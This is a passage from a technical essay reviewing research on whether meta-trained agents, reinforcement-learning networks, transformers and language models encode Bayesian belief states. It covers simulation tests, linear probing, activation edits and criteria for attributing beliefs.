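In meta-training, a network is trained on many tasks drawn at random and must use its memory to infer which one it currently faces. The task is then a hidden state, and the ideal solution is Bayesian. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTM agents with exact Bayesian solutions on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. If each pull either wins or loses, the agent only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each machine.

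Their test uses the idea of simulation from computer science. They trained one function to translate the network's memory states into Bayesian states, and another to translate back. Each translation should preserve how the states change after new inputs and which outputs they produce. If both translations work, the network and the Bayesian agent are doing equivalent computations.

The trained agents behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian ones, and the errors in translating states were low in almost all cases. But the state errors alone often did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which even a recurrent network with random weights retains information about its past inputs, and a flexible decoder can compute a belief from it.

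*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a wider range of tasks, including the tiger problem and a version in which the tiger moves. One agent learned both its memory and its policy from reward. Another had a memory trained only to predict observations and rewards, and a separate policy network that acted on that memory. Both came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the memory trained by prediction matched the Bayesian states more closely.

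The reward-trained agents' errors were largest when translating from Bayesian states to network states. A large error in that direction means the belief does not determine the network's memory, because the network distinguishes histories that have the same posterior. In the tiger problem, for example, it might store the order of the reports as well as the net count. The networks kept extra information, which is unsurprising when nothing penalises it, so this result doesn't show that reward-trained networks find something smaller than the belief.

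Predictive training also improved performance on the harder tasks. One was a bandit with eleven arms, where ten arms give a reward of 1 or 5 and the last gives little reward but reveals which arm gives 5. Only the agent with predictive training learned to pull the informative arm and then use what it had learned. On the moving tiger task, where agents trained with reports that were right 70 percent of the time, the agent with predictive training also adapted better when accuracy rose to 80 percent, scoring −15.9 against −25.6 for the agent without it.

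Kuo and colleagues call the belief the minimal sufficient statistic, but carrying out a single policy may require less. Their tasks contain no persistent irrelevant variables, so the results can't show whether predictive training keeps the full belief or only the relevant part.

### Small networks and states that go unlearned

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) varied the size of their networks' memory in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*. The networks predicted future reward in tasks that neuroscientists had given to mice, in which a smell usually comes before a drink. In one task, the drink did not arrive on a tenth of trials, so the mouse could not be sure whether to keep waiting. The model of this task has 25 hidden states, most of which record the time since the last event.

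A linear readout from networks with 50 units explained 67 percent of the variance in the beliefs after training, compared with 41 percent before. Networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, but a linear readout from them explained much less of the variance. This comes close to showing directly that a small memory can predict reward without containing a readable full belief. However, part of the drop comes from the measurement itself, because a linear readout from two units can produce only a two-dimensional set of values. It could not fully reproduce 25-dimensional beliefs even if the two units encoded them nonlinearly.

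Hennig and colleagues also found that a decoder could recover beliefs well from large untrained networks. How activity changed over time was a better sign of learning. In this task, a smell should affect the belief for up to 14 steps and a drink for only 10. Every trained network of the standard size took longer to settle after a smell than after a drink, while the untrained ones did not show this pattern.

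Sometimes a network fails to learn a state it needs. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer small machines whose current state was hidden. In the simplest task, symbols arrive one at a time, the agent chooses about half of them, and it earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. One standard algorithm did no better than random play, and its network contained no readable information about whether the count was odd or even. A stronger algorithm did better but learned the state only partially.

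Allchin then tested 103 machines in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so different states stay different when they receive the same symbols. In 86 cases, the trained network did not encode the state well enough to pass the test. Most of these agents also earned little reward and few earned high reward, so they had mainly failed to learn rather than found a simpler memory. Allchin points out that the visible symbols determine the hidden state exactly, so the experiments concern remembering and computing, not tracking uncertainty.

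Training a network to predict a signal helped only when the signal carried information about the state. On a task that required counting in fives, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state on a tenth of the steps. Training the network to predict this signal raised reward from 0.90 to 0.93 of the optimum, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on episodes longer than those it had trained on. Predicting a signal that was pure noise did not help.

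### Why prediction is a different case

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) studied networks trained to predict sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits visible symbols. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for one such process the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear projection of the trained network's activity closely reproduced that fractal.

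*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the operation that lets a transformer draw on earlier symbols, as moving information within this space of beliefs. It describes the earlier work as showing that a transformer that minimises its next-symbol error must represent the probabilities of the entire future. That is too strong as a general claim, because a transformer can reread the whole sequence at every step. Predicting the next symbol therefore does not by itself require it to store everything it will need later.

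In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to six openly available language models. They prompted the language models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of language model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the activity contained information about the belief beyond what the next-letter probabilities could explain.

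Balcells and colleagues then edited the model's activity, replacing the part that represented one belief with the part for another. The model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated random belief did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone. But a belief determines the next-letter probabilities, so the edits may have worked by changing those. They leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

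The models also held more information than they used. In the main model tested, the beliefs were readable from its activity, but its final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly reports that when a transformer was trained on recorded behaviour, the goals behind that behaviour became linearly decodable from its deeper layers, although the data did not state them. Inferring someone's goals makes it easier to predict what they will do next.

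The theory of observation-predictive statistics leads us to expect these results, but the tiger problem with ten unrelated lamps shows why we can infer little from them about agents trained for reward. A predictor that knows a lamp's setting has 0.34 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's next reading, and one that has forgotten it has 1 bit, so forgetting one lamp adds 0.66 bits of uncertainty per step. Forgetting the tiger's position adds at most 0.39 bits, because the tiger reports are less reliable. A network trained to predict observations therefore gains more from remembering any one lamp than from remembering the tiger's position, even though remembering the lamps doesn't help a network trained for reward.

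Many current agents start as language models trained on prediction and then learn from rewards. If such an agent holds beliefs, they may have come from the prediction training. Showing that the reward training produced them would require comparing the agent with the model before that training.

### Decoding, updating and using

There are at least three possible criteria for calling a memory a belief: an observer can decode the posterior from it, it changes as Bayes' rule requires, or it guides the agent's actions.

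Decoding is the easiest test to pass. A complete record of the agent's history passes it, since anyone with the true model can compute the posterior from the record. Untrained networks often pass it approximately. A powerful decoder makes the test even easier, because the decoder may be doing the inference the experimenter attributes to the network.

If a decoder gives the exact posterior after every history, checking the updates adds little, because the decoded values automatically follow Bayes' rule however the agent stores its information. The test is stronger if the agent's internal state must also be recoverable from the posterior, as in the work of Mikulik and colleagues. A complete record of the history then fails, because many different records correspond to one posterior.

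An experimenter can test whether an agent uses the posterior by changing its memory and seeing whether it acts differently. In the tiger problem, raising the agent's posterior probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.85 to 0.97 should make it stop listening and open the right-hand door. The change has to produce the action that is best under the new belief, since damaging almost any part of a network will change its behaviour.

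These requirements come apart in simple cases:

| What the agent keeps | The posterior can be decoded | The posterior determines the memory | Changing it can change an action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every tiger report, in order | Yes | No | Yes |
| The posterior for the tiger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The posterior for an unrelated lamp | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reported side, in the corridor with the dial | No | Yes | Yes |

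In the last row, the agent has forgotten the dial's reading, so nobody could recover the posterior from its memory.

Language-model agents can also fail to act on their beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs as a remedy. Its agents write out their beliefs, which can be compared with the exact posterior in some of its games. However, a written belief may not be what determines the agent's next move.

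### Beliefs that an observer can always supply

Virgo and colleagues show how little it can take to describe an agent as having beliefs. In their setting, the agent and its environment are deterministic, and a belief is a set of states the environment might be in, without probabilities. The agent succeeds if the pair $(x,y)$ of its memory state $x$ and the environment state $y$ always stays within some set of good pairs. It is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good pairs that the system never leaves once inside.

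An observer can then attribute to each memory state the belief

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

Suppose the agent takes action $a$, receives sensor reading $s$ and moves to memory state $x'$. Someone who knew only that the environment was in $\psi(x)$ could work out which states it might be in now. Call that set $\text{update}(\psi(x),a,s)$. Virgo and colleagues count the attributed beliefs as consistent if

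$$\text{update}(\psi(x),a,s) \subseteq \psi(x').$$

The proof takes one step. If $y$ is in $\psi(x)$, then $(x,y)$ is in $R$. The system never leaves $R$, so the next pair is also in $R$, which means the next environment state is in $\psi(x')$.

The condition allows the new belief to include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open, so the agent may forget. For example, a T-Maze agent might remember only the treasure's side and whether it has reached the junction. If success means never taking the wrong turn, an observer can say that the agent, while walking, believes the treasure is up and that it is somewhere in the corridor. That belief is consistent even though the agent could have tracked its exact position by counting its steps. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks encoded their position almost exactly, but both kinds of agent have beliefs in this sense.

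An observer can also say that a doorstop, which has one memory state, permanently believes the door to be in one of the states in $R$. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and call such models trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change substantially with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses what counts as success and which set $R$ to use, so different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

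Sets of possibilities are too coarse for the tiger problem, as they were in worst-case control. An agent that believed only "left or right" would have no reason to open a door at a lead of two but not at a lead of one.

In a stronger sense, an agent has a belief if it encodes the probabilities themselves in memory, updates them correctly when new evidence arrives, and uses them to choose its actions. In this sense, the claim about simple agents could be false, so it is worth testing. The five-state tiger controller is a borderline case because it appears to meet all three conditions from a fresh start.

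An experimenter could tell the difference by making the agent listen again when it is about to open a door. If the agent has heard two more reports of "left" than of "right" and then hears another "left", the posterior rises from 0.970 to 0.995. But the controller returns to its starting state, as it would after opening the right-hand door, and behaves as though the odds were even.
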